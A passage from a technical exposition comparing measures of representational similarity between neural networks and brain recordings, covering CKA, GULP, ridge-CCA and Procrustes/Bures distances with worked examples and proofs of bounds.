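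Few have disputed this interpretation of the standard measures. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which criticises the use of similarity scores in neuroscience, accepts that CKA and related measures compare linear readouts. It objects that such a comparison can miss differences in how populations of neurons are organised internally.

### The trouble with white-noise targets

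Almost no one would want to predict a white-noise target, because it gives unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs of the same dog, while a real task would nearly always give them the same value. Linear readouts are also bad at predicting such targets. On average, a least squares readout with N independent units fitted to M images captures a fraction N/M of the target's variance, which is about 5% for 512 units and 10,000 images. The score therefore measures how much two networks agree on the small part of a random labelling that they happen to fit.

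Setting K_z = I gives every pattern equal weight. This seems fair when nobody knows what the later tasks will be, but it is a strong assumption about them. In the running example, it makes the third feature, r, as important as colour and shape. Suppose instead that the later tasks involve only colour and shape, in equal measure. For the ridge reader with λ = 0.1, the similarity of representations 1 and 2 stays at 0.85, while that of representations 1 and 3 rises from 0.76 to 0.87. Representation 1 is then more similar to representation 3 than to representation 2, although the reader is the same.

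In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues describe a way to give random tasks some structure. They treat a task as a function η that assigns a value to every possible input, and draw it from a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the inputs. One common covariance is

q(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖²/(2γ))

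so nearby inputs tend to have similar target values, and a larger γ makes the functions smoother. Evaluating q at every pair of the M inputs gives K_z. As γ shrinks to zero, the covariance between any two different inputs vanishes, and white noise returns as a limiting case.

In the example, the four inputs can be placed at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, with colour along one axis and shape along the other. If e = exp(−2/γ) is the covariance between neighbouring corners, K_z has the eigenvalue 1 − e² for both colour and shape, and (1 − e)² for r. The weight of r relative to the other two is therefore (1 − e)/(1 + e). It falls as the tasks get smoother, because r changes along every side of the square, while colour and shape each change along only two. At γ = 2 this weight is 0.46, and representations 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.82 for the ridge reader with λ = 0.1. At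 γ = 8 the weight is 0.12 and the similarity is 0.86, just above the 0.85 of representations 1 and 2. The two pairs change order at about γ = 5, where the length scale √γ is slightly more than the distance between neighbouring inputs.

The appendix also proves that, when b is positive, the average similarity per input, Tr(K_X K_z K_Y)/M, converges to a fixed value as the number of inputs grows. If inputs never repeat, that value is zero for white-noise tasks, because Tr(K_X K_Y) stays bounded while M increases. CKA does not also go to zero only because its numerator and denominator shrink together. Smooth tasks do not have this problem, since extra inputs are more samples of a function that the readout can already partly predict.

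A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs, however, and a suitable one is hard to define for images. Two photographs of the same dog can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat in the same pose, so a prior that is smooth in pixels would replace one unrealistic set of tasks with another. Harvey and colleagues leave a full investigation to later work.

### Taking the targets from brains and labelled data

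Measured targets can also replace the prior. In their 2025 abstract, Harvey and colleagues used the response of each voxel (a small volume of tissue in a brain scan) in one person's V4 to 1,000 photographs as a target. These responses determine K_z. They used these targets to compare V4 recordings from four people and 56 networks, some trained to classify images and some with random weights. They converted each pair's average similarity to an angle by taking its arccosine.

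Among the trained networks, a low-dimensional map of these angles showed clusters much like those from CKA. The researchers suggest that this may justify CKA as a reasonable summary when nobody knows which targets to use. The evidence is modest, because two maps can look alike even when many individual distances differ. V4 voxels are also just one set of targets, and they respond to a broad mixture of visual features, so they tell us less about narrow tasks, where white noise is most likely to mislead.

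Neuroscientists more often use linear regression to measure how well each network predicts the voxels, which gives each network a score but doesn't give a distance between networks. Suppose the targets are colour and shape. If one network encodes colour and r, and another encodes shape and r, each predicts a different target perfectly. Regression therefore gives them equal scores, even though their average decoding similarity on those two targets is zero.

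A regression score can also be high when two datasets encode behaviourally important variables differently. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusts artificial data until it scores highly against neural recordings, then tests how well a linear classifier can decode the variables of the animals' task. Even with cross-validation and regularisation, a high score did not guarantee that the artificial data encoded those variables as the recordings did. Regression onto neural activity gives most weight to the patterns with the largest variance, which may not include the task variables.

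*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) bases its comparison on category labels. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, it finds the weighted sum of activations in each system that best separates the two. The value of this sum for an image shows how strongly the readout favours one category. The method then correlates these values between two systems, one category at a time, and averages the results. Any two accurate readouts would separate cars from planes, so correlating within a category removes that shared difference and measures whether the same cars are easy or hard to classify in both systems.

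The readout here is linear discriminant analysis, which for two categories of equal size picks the same direction as least squares on labels of +1 and −1. To reduce fitting to noise, Qian and colleagues first keep only 25 principal components. Weights then carry no penalty within those components and must be zero outside them, whereas ridge regression would increase the penalty gradually across components. They also split each system's units into halves and use the agreement between halves to correct for noise.

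They applied the method to 3,200 images in eight categories, with recordings from two macaques' V4 and the neighbouring visual area IT. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and the networks that classified ImageNet most accurately tended to match the monkeys least (r = −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. These results conflict with some earlier reports that more accurate networks are more brain-like, but they are suggestive at best because they come from only two animals, with about 100 neurons from each. The paper offers only preliminary comparisons with representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA, so it is hard to tell how much of the discrepancy comes from using real tasks.

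Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are interchangeable for a fine-grained task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser task derived from it, provided the family of predictors can include the coarsening step. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. They measured similarity by stitching one network's layer to another's classifier and recording how much accuracy remained, taking the worse of the two directions. For the same networks, similarity on the 20 superclasses was at least as high as on the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to training noise.

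For linear readouts with a quadratic penalty, the corresponding result follows from K alone. The target for a superclass is the sum of the targets for its classes, and K maps a sum of targets to the sum of their predictions. Two readers that agree exactly on every class therefore agree on every superclass. If they agree only approximately, their differences on the classes in a superclass can add up or cancel.

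Agreement on every target requires K_X = K_Y. If K_z gives some weight to every pattern, an average squared distance of zero also implies K_X = K_Y. This holds whether the targets are white noise or smooth functions, so choosing between them changes only how much each difference counts. With a short list of targets, some differences can have no effect on the distance. For example, if colour is the only task, representations 1 and 3 are at distance zero for every reader in the table.

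## Computing GULP and reading its value

GULP, which stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", covers all tasks at once. Boix-Adserà and colleagues contrast it with ordinary probing, where a researcher picks the tasks by hand.

Their definition starts from a random input with a random label. The regression function η gives the average label at each input. With squared error, the best ridge weights depend on the labels only through η, so label noise drops out and η plays the part of the target z. Both representations must have mean zero and total variance 1. For a fixed λ above zero, GULP is the largest root-mean-square gap between the two ridge readouts' predictions, over all regression functions whose own root-mean-square value is at most 1. For M equally likely inputs, this is

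d(X, Y) = max √((1/M)‖K_X z − K_Y z‖²), over all z with (1/M)‖z‖² ≤ 1

### The trace formula

The definition involves infinitely many tasks, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace it with a formula that needs only covariance matrices. With C_XY = XᵀY/M for the cross-covariance between the units of the two networks, the formula is

d² = Tr[(C_X + λI)⁻¹C_X(C_X + λI)⁻¹C_X] + Tr[(C_Y + λI)⁻¹C_Y(C_Y + λI)⁻¹C_Y] − 2Tr[(C_X + λI)⁻¹C_XY(C_Y + λI)⁻¹C_XYᵀ]

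Since K_X = X(C_X + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/M, moving factors around the trace shows that the formula's three terms are Tr(K_X²), Tr(K_Y²) and −2Tr(K_X K_Y). They sum to ‖K_X − K_Y‖²_F, which is also the average squared gap over white-noise targets.

The computation has five steps, shown here for representations 1 and 2 with λ = 0.1.

1. Subtract each unit's mean. The example is already centred.
2. Divide each matrix by the square root of its total variance, which is already 1 here.
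3. Form the covariance matrices. C_X has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, C_Y has 0.1 and 0.9, and C_XY has 0.3 and 0.3. All other entries are zero.
4. Add λ to each diagonal entry of C_X and C_Y, then invert. The inverses have diagonals of 1 and 5, and of 5 and 1.
5. Take the traces. Tr(K_X²) and Tr(K_Y²) are both 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, and Tr(K_X K_Y) is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. The squared distance is 1.06 + 1.06 − 1.8 = 0.32, and GULP is its square root, 0.57.

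Forming the covariance matrix of k units takes about Mk² multiplications, and inverting it takes about k³. For two layers of 512 units and 10,000 images, the three covariance matrices need about 8 billion multiplications, and the inverses add little. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Uniform Kernel Prober*, extend GULP to a nonlinear form of ridge regression, and they put the cost of both distances at the cube of the number of inputs. That is the cost of working with tables of inner products between inputs, through the equivalent expression

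K_X = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + MλI)⁻¹

With 10,000 images, this takes about a trillion multiplications. It makes sense for GULP itself only when the layers have more units than there are inputs. A researcher comparing many networks can also invert each covariance matrix once and reuse the inverse, so each new pair needs only a new cross-covariance.

### Why the formula gives a distance

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the triangle inequality by turning each representation into a kernel, a function that assigns a number to every pair of inputs. If x and x′ are the activation vectors for two inputs, the kernel's value for the pair is

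xᵀ(C_X + λI)⁻¹x′

This is M times the matching entry of K_X. Averaging the squared difference between two networks' kernels over all pairs of inputs gives ‖K_X − K_Y‖²_F again. A kernel on M inputs is a list of M² numbers, so GULP is, up to a constant factor, the straight-line distance between two points in a space with M² dimensions. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, as all straight-line distances do.

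Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur point out that if one team compares network A with a baseline and another compares network B with the same baseline, the triangle inequality bounds the distance between A and B without a new experiment. Both teams must have used the same inputs and λ. In the running example with λ = 0.1, representation 1 is 0.57 from representation 2 and 0.71 from representation 3. Representations 2 and 3 can therefore be at most 1.27 apart, and the actual distance is 1.10. The squared values violate the inequality, since 0.32 + 0.50 is well below 1.22, so it is important to take the square root before clustering.

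GULP is strictly a pseudometric, because two different matrices can be at distance zero. When λ is above zero, this happens only for rotated or reflected copies, because K_X then determines all the inner products between activation vectors:

XXᵀ/M = λK_X(I − K_X)⁻¹

Two representations of different widths can be at distance zero if a rotation reduces the extra units to zero. For example, a single unit carrying p is at distance zero from a pair of units that each carry p/√2, because rotating the pair puts all of p on one unit and leaves the other at zero.

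At λ = 0, I − K_X has no inverse. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the distance at λ = 0 is zero exactly when an invertible linear map relates the two representations.

### The formula does not compute the stated maximum

The definition and the formula do not agree. In the definition, the factors of 1/M cancel, leaving the operator norm of K_X − K_Y, which is its largest absolute eigenvalue. The formula gives the Frobenius norm, which combines all the eigenvalues. The two norms are equal only if K_X − K_Y has at most one nonzero eigenvalue.

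The discrepancy comes from one step in an appendix to the GULP paper. Let dᵢ be row i of K_X − K_Y. The predictions for input i differ by dᵢ·z, so the squared gap over all inputs is the sum of (dᵢ·z)². The definition maximizes this sum over a single task z, but the proof moves the maximum inside the average over inputs, which lets each input have its own worst task. The maximum of (dᵢ·z)² over unit-length z is ‖dᵢ‖², and these maxima add up to the squared Frobenius norm, though the z that attains the maximum for one row generally does not attain it for another.

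A small example confirms the problem. Suppose one network has two units carrying features f₁ and f₂, and another has two units carrying f₃ and f₄, with all four features uncorrelated and equally strong. At λ = 0, the first readout predicts the part of the target that lies along f₁ and f₂, and the second predicts the part along f₃ and f₄. These parts are perpendicular, so the squared length of their difference is the sum of their squared lengths, which cannot exceed the squared length of the target. The worst case is therefore 1. The target f₁ reaches it, because the first network predicts f₁ perfectly and the second predicts zero. The formula instead gives 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, or a distance of 2.

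The worst-case gap in the definition cannot exceed 1. The eigenvalues of a ridge prediction matrix lie between 0 and 1, so those of a difference between two such matrices lie between −1 and 1. Any computed GULP value above 1 must be a different quantity.

The NeurIPS version by Boix-Adserà and colleagues has the same definition and formula, and Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur repeat the step in their own proof. There seems to be no published correction, so readers may want to check the four-feature case themselves.

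Despite the error, the computed GULP is still an upper bound on the worst case, because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, a standard inequality that *CLT in Functional Linear Regression Models* uses in its proofs. The metric properties hold for the Frobenius norm without changes. The paper's experiments use the trace formula throughout, so they remain valid as tests of the Frobenius norm.

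The squared GULP is the sum of the mean squared gaps over a complete set of M uncorrelated tasks, each with a root-mean-square value of 1. The average gap is far smaller than this total. For example, a GULP of 2 on 10,000 images corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 2/√10,000 = 0.02 on a typical white-noise task, although the gap may be close to 1 on particular tasks.

The two norms can also rank pairs of networks differently. If one pair's predictions differ by 0.9 on a single task and agree on everything uncorrelated with it, both norms are 0.9. If another pair's predictions differ by 0.2 on each of 100 uncorrelated tasks, the operator norm is 0.2 and the Frobenius norm is 2. A researcher worried about a large difference on any one task would prefer the second pair, while one interested in broad agreement would prefer the first.

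For small λ, the Frobenius norm is probably more useful than the worst case. At λ = 0, if two networks have the same number of independent units, the squared worst case is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the smallest canonical correlation. Two real layers with hundreds of units will almost always have some direction they do not share, so ρ is close to zero and the worst case is close to 1 for nearly every pair. The squared Frobenius norm is twice the sum of 1 − ρ² over all the canonical correlations, so it still distinguishes pairs that share most of their directions from pairs that share few. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that GULP at λ = 0 is equivalent to the mean squared CCA score for layers of equal width, but this holds for their Frobenius-norm formula and not for their worst-case definition.

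One can compute the worst case directly by starting from a random target and repeatedly applying K_X − K_Y, rescaling the result to unit length each time. The factor by which two successive applications stretch the target approaches the squared operator norm. Each application amounts to fitting two ridge regressions. The procedure also produces a target on which the gap is largest.

### What a small value guarantees

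Suppose a task z has a root-mean-square value of 1. The two readouts make errors z − K_X z and z − K_Y z, which differ by the gap between their predictions. By the triangle inequality, the two root-mean-square errors differ by at most the root-mean-square size of that gap. This is at most the operator norm of K_X − K_Y, and therefore at most GULP.

Noisy labels do not weaken the bound, because noise adds the same amount to both mean squared errors, which can only bring their square roots closer together. The bound scales with the task's root-mean-square value, so it is five times as large for a value of 5 as for a value of 1. However, it applies to the errors of the best possible ridge readouts, and readouts fitted to a few examples would make further errors.

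With λ = 0.1, the readout of shape has an error of 0.5 from representation 1 and 1 from representation 3, which cannot predict shape. The difference of 0.5 equals the operator norm, while GULP gives a looser bound of 0.71. A GULP of 1 or more does not narrow the possible difference in error, because the error of a ridge readout on such a task always lies between 0 and 1.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe similar representations as equally useful for linear tasks, which suggests equal accuracy. GULP compares predictions, and two readouts can be equally accurate while making different predictions. Consider the target (q + r)/√2 in the running example. It is positive for the red square, negative for the red circle and zero for both blue shapes. With λ = 0.1, representation 1 predicts this target only through q, and representation 3 only through r:

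| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from representation 1 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Prediction from representation 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |

Both readouts have a root-mean-square error of 0.79, but they give opposite answers for the blue shapes. The gap between them is 0.5, the largest possible for any task of this size. The two representations are interchangeable for this task if only the overall error matters, but not if a later step depends on the individual predictions.

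The distinction disappears when we require equal accuracy on every task. Let μ be the operator norm of K_X − K_Y. Some unit-length target z is then an eigenvector with K_X z = K_Y z + μz (swapping the names X and Y if necessary). The error from Y is the error from X plus μz, so its squared length is greater by

2μzᵀ(I − K_X)z + μ²

The first term cannot be negative, because the eigenvalues of K_X are at most 1. For a task with a root-mean-square value of 1, the two mean squared errors therefore differ by at least μ². So if the predictions differ on any task, the accuracies differ on some task. If the mean squared errors are within 0.01 of each other on every task with a root-mean-square value of 1, the predictions are within 0.1 of each other on all of those tasks. "Equally useful" fairly describes representations at distance zero, provided it refers to all tasks and not to a particular one.

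### Reading λ as a share of the variance

The table gives the squared GULP for the two pairs in the running example, with the squared worst case from the definition beside it.

| λ | GULP², 1 and 2 | Worst case², 1 and 2 | GULP², 1 and 3 | Worst case², 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

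GULP² is exactly twice the squared worst case in this example, because each difference matrix has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. The two pairs change order at λ = 9/70 (about 0.129), where their normalised similarities also crossed. Both squared distances are 0.38 at that value.

As λ grows, the distance between representations 1 and 3 falls steadily, because a higher penalty makes the weak features on which they differ harder to decode. The distance between representations 1 and 2 starts at zero, rises to a squared value of 0.5 at λ = 0.3, and then falls. Their difference in feature strength matters little when λ is so small that a readout can decode features of both strengths almost fully, or so large that it can decode neither. It matters most between these extremes, at the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

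Because every representation has a total variance of 1, the variance v along a principal component is also its share of the total. The readout recovers v/(v + λ) of the matching part of the target, so λ is the share at which it recovers half. It recovers 91% at ten times that share and 9% at a tenth of it. To see what a given λ means for a particular network, one can check which of its principal components have shares above λ.

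The same λ can have quite different effects in different networks. If 512 components have equal variance, each has a share of about 0.002 of the total. The readout then recovers 16% along each component at λ = 0.01 and 0.2% at λ = 1. Because no share can exceed 1, a readout at λ = 1 recovers at most 50% along any component of any network.

The scaling step also makes the recovery of a feature depend on what else the network encodes. Suppose one network encodes only colour, and another encodes colour and nine other features, all equally strongly. Colour has a share of 1 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the readouts recover 91% and 50% of it, even if the original activations encoded colour at the same strength in both. This difference makes sense if activity uses resources and the reader's limited supply has to cover the whole layer. If the reader reads from only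 the colour unit, the difference is an artefact of the scaling.

At the other extreme, when λ is far below every component's share of the variance, the squared GULP distance approaches the number of independent units in one network, plus the number in the other, minus twice the sum of the squared canonical correlations. That sum cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers, so the squared distance must be at least the difference between them. A layer with 1,000 independent units and one with 100 would have a squared distance of at least 900, even if the larger layer contained everything in the smaller. This helps explain why, at λ = 10⁻⁶, the distances between the digit-recognition networks mostly reflected the rank of their activation matrices. At that setting, a component with only a hundred-thousandth of the total variance counts almost fully.

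### Ridge-CCA as the matching inner product

The cross term in the trace formula, Tr(K_X K_Y), is a similarity measure in its own right, known as ridge-CCA or canonical ridge. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trace it to Vinod, who introduced it in 1976 to stabilise CCA when a covariance matrix is close to having no inverse. Squared GULP is related to it in the same way that the squared distance between two vectors is related to their inner product:

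d²(X, Y) = Tr(K_X²) + Tr(K_Y²) − 2Tr(K_X K_Y)

Boix-Adserà and colleagues conclude that the two measures describe the same geometry, with GULP as the distance and ridge-CCA as the inner product.

However, an inner product can be misleading as a similarity score. A fourth representation, for example, carries colour and shape with a variance of 0.5 each. With λ = 0.1, its readout recovers 83% of each feature. Its ridge-CCA score with representation 1 is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.17, but the score of representation 1 with itself is only 1.06. By this measure, representation 1 is more similar to the fourth representation than to itself. GULP avoids this problem because the distance from a representation to itself is always zero.

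GULP has a related weakness when λ is large. Two networks can have a small GULP distance even if they have no features in common. If each spreads its variance evenly over 100 features, a readout at λ = 1 recovers only about 1% of any one feature, so both networks' predictions are close to zero and differ little. Their squared GULP is 0.020, close to the 0.017 for representations 1 and 3, which share a feature with 90% of the variance. A small distance can therefore mean either that two networks agree or that the penalty shrinks both networks' predictions to nearly zero.

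Dividing ridge-CCA by ‖K_X‖_F‖K_Y‖_F separates the two cases, giving 0 for the networks with nothing in common and 0.96 for representations 1 and 3. Because this normalised score approaches CKA as λ grows, Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur infer that their distance and CKA should be linearly correlated when λ is large. The correlation need not be linear across networks whose variance is spread over different numbers of directions, because Tr(K_X²) and Tr(K_Y²) then vary from pair to pair. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a nonlinear relationship between GULP and CKA among 37 image classifiers, which they attribute to the difference in normalisation.

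## Relating decoding distance to Procrustes distance

GULP, ridge-CCA and CKA all compare prediction matrices. Procrustes distance compares the activation vectors themselves, after rotating one set to fit the other, and its definition involves no readouts or targets. It still limits how far two readouts can disagree, provided that we first rescale each representation to match the readout's penalty G:

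X̃ = XG^(−1/2)/√M

Along a principal component of variance v, this divides the activations by √(av + b), apart from the constant √M. For least squares, the result is the whitened representation. For the reader that pays only for its weights, only the overall scale changes, and ridge regression falls in between. In every case X̃X̃ᵀ = K_X, so the prediction matrix is the table of inner products between the rescaled activation vectors. The Procrustes distance between the rescaled representations is

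P = min ‖X̃ − ỸR‖_F, over all rotations and reflections R

If one layer is narrower, we add columns of zeros to it until the widths match.

Without the rescaling, the distance can be misleading. On the raw activations of the running example (divided by √M), P² is 0.8 between representations 1 and 2 and 0.2 between representations 1 and 3, even though least squares makes identical predictions from representations 1 and 2. The raw distance is informative about the reader with a = 0 and b = 1, which CKA is also based on.

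### The same distance from prediction matrices

Expanding the square gives

P² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2 max Tr(X̃ᵀỸR)

The maximum over R is the sum of the singular values of X̃ᵀỸ. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of X̃ᵀK_Y X̃, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K_X K_Y. We can therefore compute P without finding the rotation:

P² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F

where F, called the fidelity, is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of K_X K_Y. The right-hand side is the squared Bures distance, which quantum information theorists use to compare quantum states. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved this equality for tables of inner products in general. They also showed that the cosine of the Procrustes angle equals F/√(Tr K_X Tr K_Y), a score that others had proposed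 independently as normalised Bures similarity. Since the Bures distance obeys the triangle inequality, so does Procrustes distance between layers of different widths.

The average decoding similarity, Tr(K_X K_Y), is the sum of the eigenvalues of K_X K_Y, while F is the sum of their square roots. The square root gives weak shared features much more influence on F.

### Two bounds

Let D² be the average squared gap between the two readouts' predictions over white-noise targets, so D² = ‖K_X − K_Y‖²_F. Let α = Tr K_X and β = Tr K_Y. The remaining quantity is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y. Some eigenvalues δᵢ of this difference are usually negative, so the definition uses their absolute values:

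R_Δ = (Σ|δᵢ|)² / Σδᵢ²

Here it counts the directions along which the two matrices differ. If α = β, the eigenvalues sum to zero, which makes R_Δ at least 2. Harvey and colleagues proved in 2024 that

(α + β) − √((α + β)² − R_Δ D²) ≤ P² ≤ √(R_Δ D²)

Solving for the decoding distance gives an equivalent statement:

P⁴/R_Δ ≤ D² ≤ (2(α + β)P² − P⁴)/R_Δ

The table applies the bounds to the reader with a = 0 and b = 1. Its last row is for the earlier pair of networks that share no features and each spread their variance evenly over 100 features. Every representation has total variance 1, so α = β = 1 and P² is at most 2.

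| Pair | R_Δ | D² | Lower bound on P² | P² | Upper bound on P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Representations 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 unshared features each | 200 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Why the bounds hold

The proof is short when the two prediction matrices have the same eigenvectors, as in all three rows. Let k and l be their eigenvalues along one direction. Then P² is the sum of (√k − √l)² over all directions, and √(R_Δ D²) is the sum of |k − l|. These are related by

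|k − l| = |√k − √l| (√k + √l)

The second factor is at least as large as the first, so (√k − √l)² ≤ |k − l|. Summing this inequality over all directions gives the upper bound on P². The two sides are equal when each direction either has the same strength in both networks or is missing from one of them. Representations 1 and 3 meet this condition because they share colour at full strength and have one unshared feature each.

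For the lower bound, we apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same product:

(Σ|k − l|)² ≤ Σ(√k − √l)² · Σ(√k + √l)² = P²(2(α + β) − P²)

The left side is R_Δ D², so this inequality is the upper bound on D², and rearranging it gives the lower bound on P². Equality holds when the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller is the same along every direction. For representations 1 and 2, this ratio is 9 for both colour and shape, although one representation has the larger eigenvalue for colour and the other has it for shape.

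The eigenvectors generally differ, so Harvey and colleagues use two results from matrix theory. For the upper bound, they note that the symmetric square root of K_X is a representation with prediction matrix K_X. The best rotation brings the two square roots at least as close as they are without rotation, so P² ≤ ‖K_X^(1/2) − K_Y^(1/2)‖²_F. By the Powers–Størmer inequality, the right-hand side is at most Σ|δᵢ|.

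The lower bound adapts the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities, which relate two measures of how easily one can tell quantum states apart. By Uhlmann's theorem, we can rotate X̃ and Ỹ, without changing K_X or K_Y, until their inner product equals F. We then flatten each matrix into a vector and take the vector's outer product with itself, which gives two rank-one matrices. The absolute eigenvalues of their difference sum to √((α + β)² − 4F²). The partial trace maps the rank-one matrices to K_X and K_Y and cannot increase this sum. Therefore Σ|δᵢ| ≤ √((α + β)² − 4F²), and substituting 2F = α + β − P² gives the bound.

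### Small differences in many directions

A small Procrustes distance forces a small decoding distance. For ridge regression there is a simpler bound that does not involve α, β or R_Δ. If Ỹ is already rotated into its best position, then

K_X − K_Y = X̃(X̃ − Ỹ)ᵀ + (X̃ − Ỹ)Ỹᵀ

Ridge prediction matrices have no eigenvalue above 1, so multiplying a matrix by X̃ or Ỹ cannot increase its Frobenius norm. It follows that D ≤ 2P. If P is 0.05, the root-mean-square difference between the two readouts' predictions is at most 0.1 on every task with a root-mean-square value of 1.

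The converse holds only when R_Δ is small. In the table, representations 1 and 3 have the same decoding distance as the networks with 100 unshared features, but those networks are as far apart in Procrustes distance as two representations can be. They differ along 200 directions, by only 0.01 in each. Because the directions are perpendicular, D² is the sum of the squared differences, 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. When the features are unshared, P² is the sum of the differences themselves, 200 × 0.01 = 2. On a random task, most of these small differences have little effect on the prediction, but Procrustes distance counts the variance behind them in full.

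The decoding distance D and the Procrustes distance P can differ by a large factor when a penalised readout recovers features only weakly. A feature that one network lacks, and that the readout recovers from the other with eigenvalue e, adds e² to D² and e to P². These contributions are 0.81 and 0.9 when e = 0.9, but 0.0001 and 0.01 when e = 0.01. Least squares recovers every available feature fully, so the difference nearly disappears. For layers with equal numbers of independent units, D² is then the sum of 2(1 − ρ²) over the canonical correlations ρ, and P² is the sum of 2(1 − ρ), so D² lies between P² and 2P² however many directions there are.

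Decoding distance and Procrustes distance can rank representations in opposite orders, even for the same readout. At λ = 0.3, the ridge readout recovers the strong feature with eigenvalue 0.75 and the weak one with eigenvalue 0.25. Representation 1 is then closer to representation 3 than to representation 2 in squared decoding distance (0.125 versus 0.5), but closer to representation 2 in squared Procrustes distance (0.27 versus 0.5). The decoding distances change order at λ = 0.129, and the Procrustes distances only at λ = 0.54.

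### Testing the asymmetry on neural recordings

Before Harvey and colleagues proved their bounds, Cloos and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry by experiment in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They used recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. They averaged over trials to get 462 rows (42 conditions at 11 time points) and reduced the 1,220 neurons to the 278 principal components that held 99% of the variance.

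The experiment tested which pairs of CKA and Procrustes scores an artificial dataset could have against these recordings. The Procrustes score was the Procrustes angle, rescaled so that 1 means identical. For each pair of target scores on a grid, an optimiser adjusted the artificial data to bring both scores as close to their targets as it could. High Procrustes similarity always came with high CKA, but high CKA also occurred with much lower Procrustes similarity. Unregularised linear regression behaved like CKA. A Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a regression score above 0.9, but a regression score of 0.9 allowed a wide range of Procrustes scores. Scores from regression with a penalty and cross-validation across conditions could vary independently of the Procrustes score.

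Each dataset with high CKA and low Procrustes similarity shows that high CKA does not imply high Procrustes similarity. The claim that high Procrustes similarity implies high CKA is less secure, because it rests on the optimiser's failure to find an exception for a single set of recordings.

A second analysis helps explain the asymmetry. Cloos and colleagues replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance. To a good approximation, this lowers normalised Bures similarity by the component's share of the total variance, and CKA by the component's share of the sum of squared variances. Scores from five neural datasets closely matched these predictions. Turning representation 1 into representation 3 likewise replaces a component that has 10% of the variance, which lowers normalised Bures similarity to 0.9 but CKA only to 0.99.

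Harvey and colleagues describe their bounds as formalising the experimental result. The bounds do so for the distances, but CKA also divides by the Frobenius norms of the prediction matrices, so two networks can have a high normalised Bures similarity and a low CKA. Suppose one network has its variance spread evenly over 1,000 features, and a second has 90% of its variance spread evenly over the same features and 10% in one additional feature. With a = 0 and b = 1, their normalised Bures similarity is 0.95 and D² is only 0.01, which is consistent with the bounds. Their CKA is 0.27, because the single strong feature dominates the second network's norm. Such cases are probably rare in recordings with a few dominant components.

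The general bounds relating CKA to normalised Bures similarity are loose. The 2023 paper by Harvey and colleagues shows that if both prediction matrices have rank r, the square of normalised Bures similarity lies between CKA/r and r·CKA. In their simulations with random matrices, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that high linear CKA does imply high Procrustes similarity, after allowing for a difference in scale. This can be reconciled with the experiment. CKA equals 1 only if the two tables of inner products are proportional, and the Procrustes angle is then zero. For a fixed set of inputs, the Procrustes angle must therefore be close to zero when CKA is close enough to 1, but how close CKA must be depends on the number of weak directions. If two networks share one feature that carries half the variance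 in each, and each spreads the other half evenly over 100 features of its own, their CKA is 0.99 but their normalised Bures similarity is only 0.5.

### When to use the stricter measure

For a known reader and broad, unspecified tasks, the decoding distance is the more direct measure. Procrustes distance would penalise a network for lacking features that this reader barely uses. It is more useful when the reader is not known for certain, for example when a later system might have enough data to exploit weak features, and when wrongly calling two networks interchangeable would have serious consequences. Another option is to recompute the decoding distance with a smaller λ, which makes explicit which reader the comparison is meant to cover.

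The monkey recordings give some reason to worry about weak features. Even with CKA near 1, artificial data optimised for CKA did not match the recordings in how well a classifier could decode whether colour or motion was relevant. With data optimised for Procrustes similarity, the classifier recovered most of this information once the score passed about 0.8. In another dataset, from prefrontal cortex, a score of about 0.5 was enough, so the threshold depends on the dataset.

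Greater strictness can also help tell kinds of network apart. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that Procrustes distance separates model families better than linear regression does, with a d′ (the gap between average scores, relative to their spread) of 3.03 against 2.02. However, Procrustes distance adds up small errors along with small differences. Noise in neural recordings usually affects many directions at once, so it can produce a large distance between two recordings of the same population.

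## Using classifiers, kernels or random readouts instead

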